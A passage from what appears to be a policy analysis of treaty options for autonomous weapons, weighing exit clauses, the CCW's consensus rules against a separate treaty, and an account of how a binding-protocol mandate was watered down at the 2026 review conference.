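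The remaining option is to make the treaty easier to leave. A party to the Chemical Weapons Convention can leave on 90 days' notice, even during a war, if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, yet no state has left. The landmine ban has a stricter exit clause and has lost five members. The comparison is weak because gas is less useful than mines, but it suggests that strict exit clauses do little to keep members in. The drawback of an easy exit for autonomous weapons is that members could give notice as a war approached and have the software running by the time it started.

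### Consensus or a separate treaty

The choice of forum affects both the content of the rules and whom they bind. Under the CCW's general terms, a state must follow a protocol when fighting an enemy that has not joined it only if that enemy accepts and applies it. The Mine Ban Treaty binds its members whoever they are fighting. A state that fears Russia would therefore give up much less by joining a CCW protocol than a separate treaty with the same rules. But civilians would lose the protocol's protection wherever one side had refused it, though the general laws of war would still apply.

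The CCW's working methods are harder on small delegations. A revised draft of the expert group's report circulated on 3 September, a day before its adoption (UNODA, 2026). The United States and Russia each brought about ten legal experts, and Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, reports that smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

In November the review conference went through a similar process over the mandate for further talks. Løvold (2026) recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 began the week with clear majority support. By Thursday evening its operative parts were all in square brackets, which mark disputed text. Over Friday night the "protocol" became an "instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the draft still contained "negotiate"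 and "prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three they were gone.

Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people will have to work elsewhere. That would follow the path taken on landmines, a comparison CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots* also makes. But consensus can produce strong rules. The Conference on Disarmament, which also works by consensus, successfully negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention because Washington and Moscow both wanted it.

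If the major powers did not take part in negotiations, supporters could probably agree on the ICRC's two additions and a stricter duty of human control. Those include some of the rules that would disadvantage a threatened state most, and its rival would probably not sign. Some threatened states might still want to help write them. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Creutz, 2026) notes that the Nordic countries were among 42 states that declared a "need for urgent action" in September 2025, two months after Finland gave notice that it was leaving the landmine ban.
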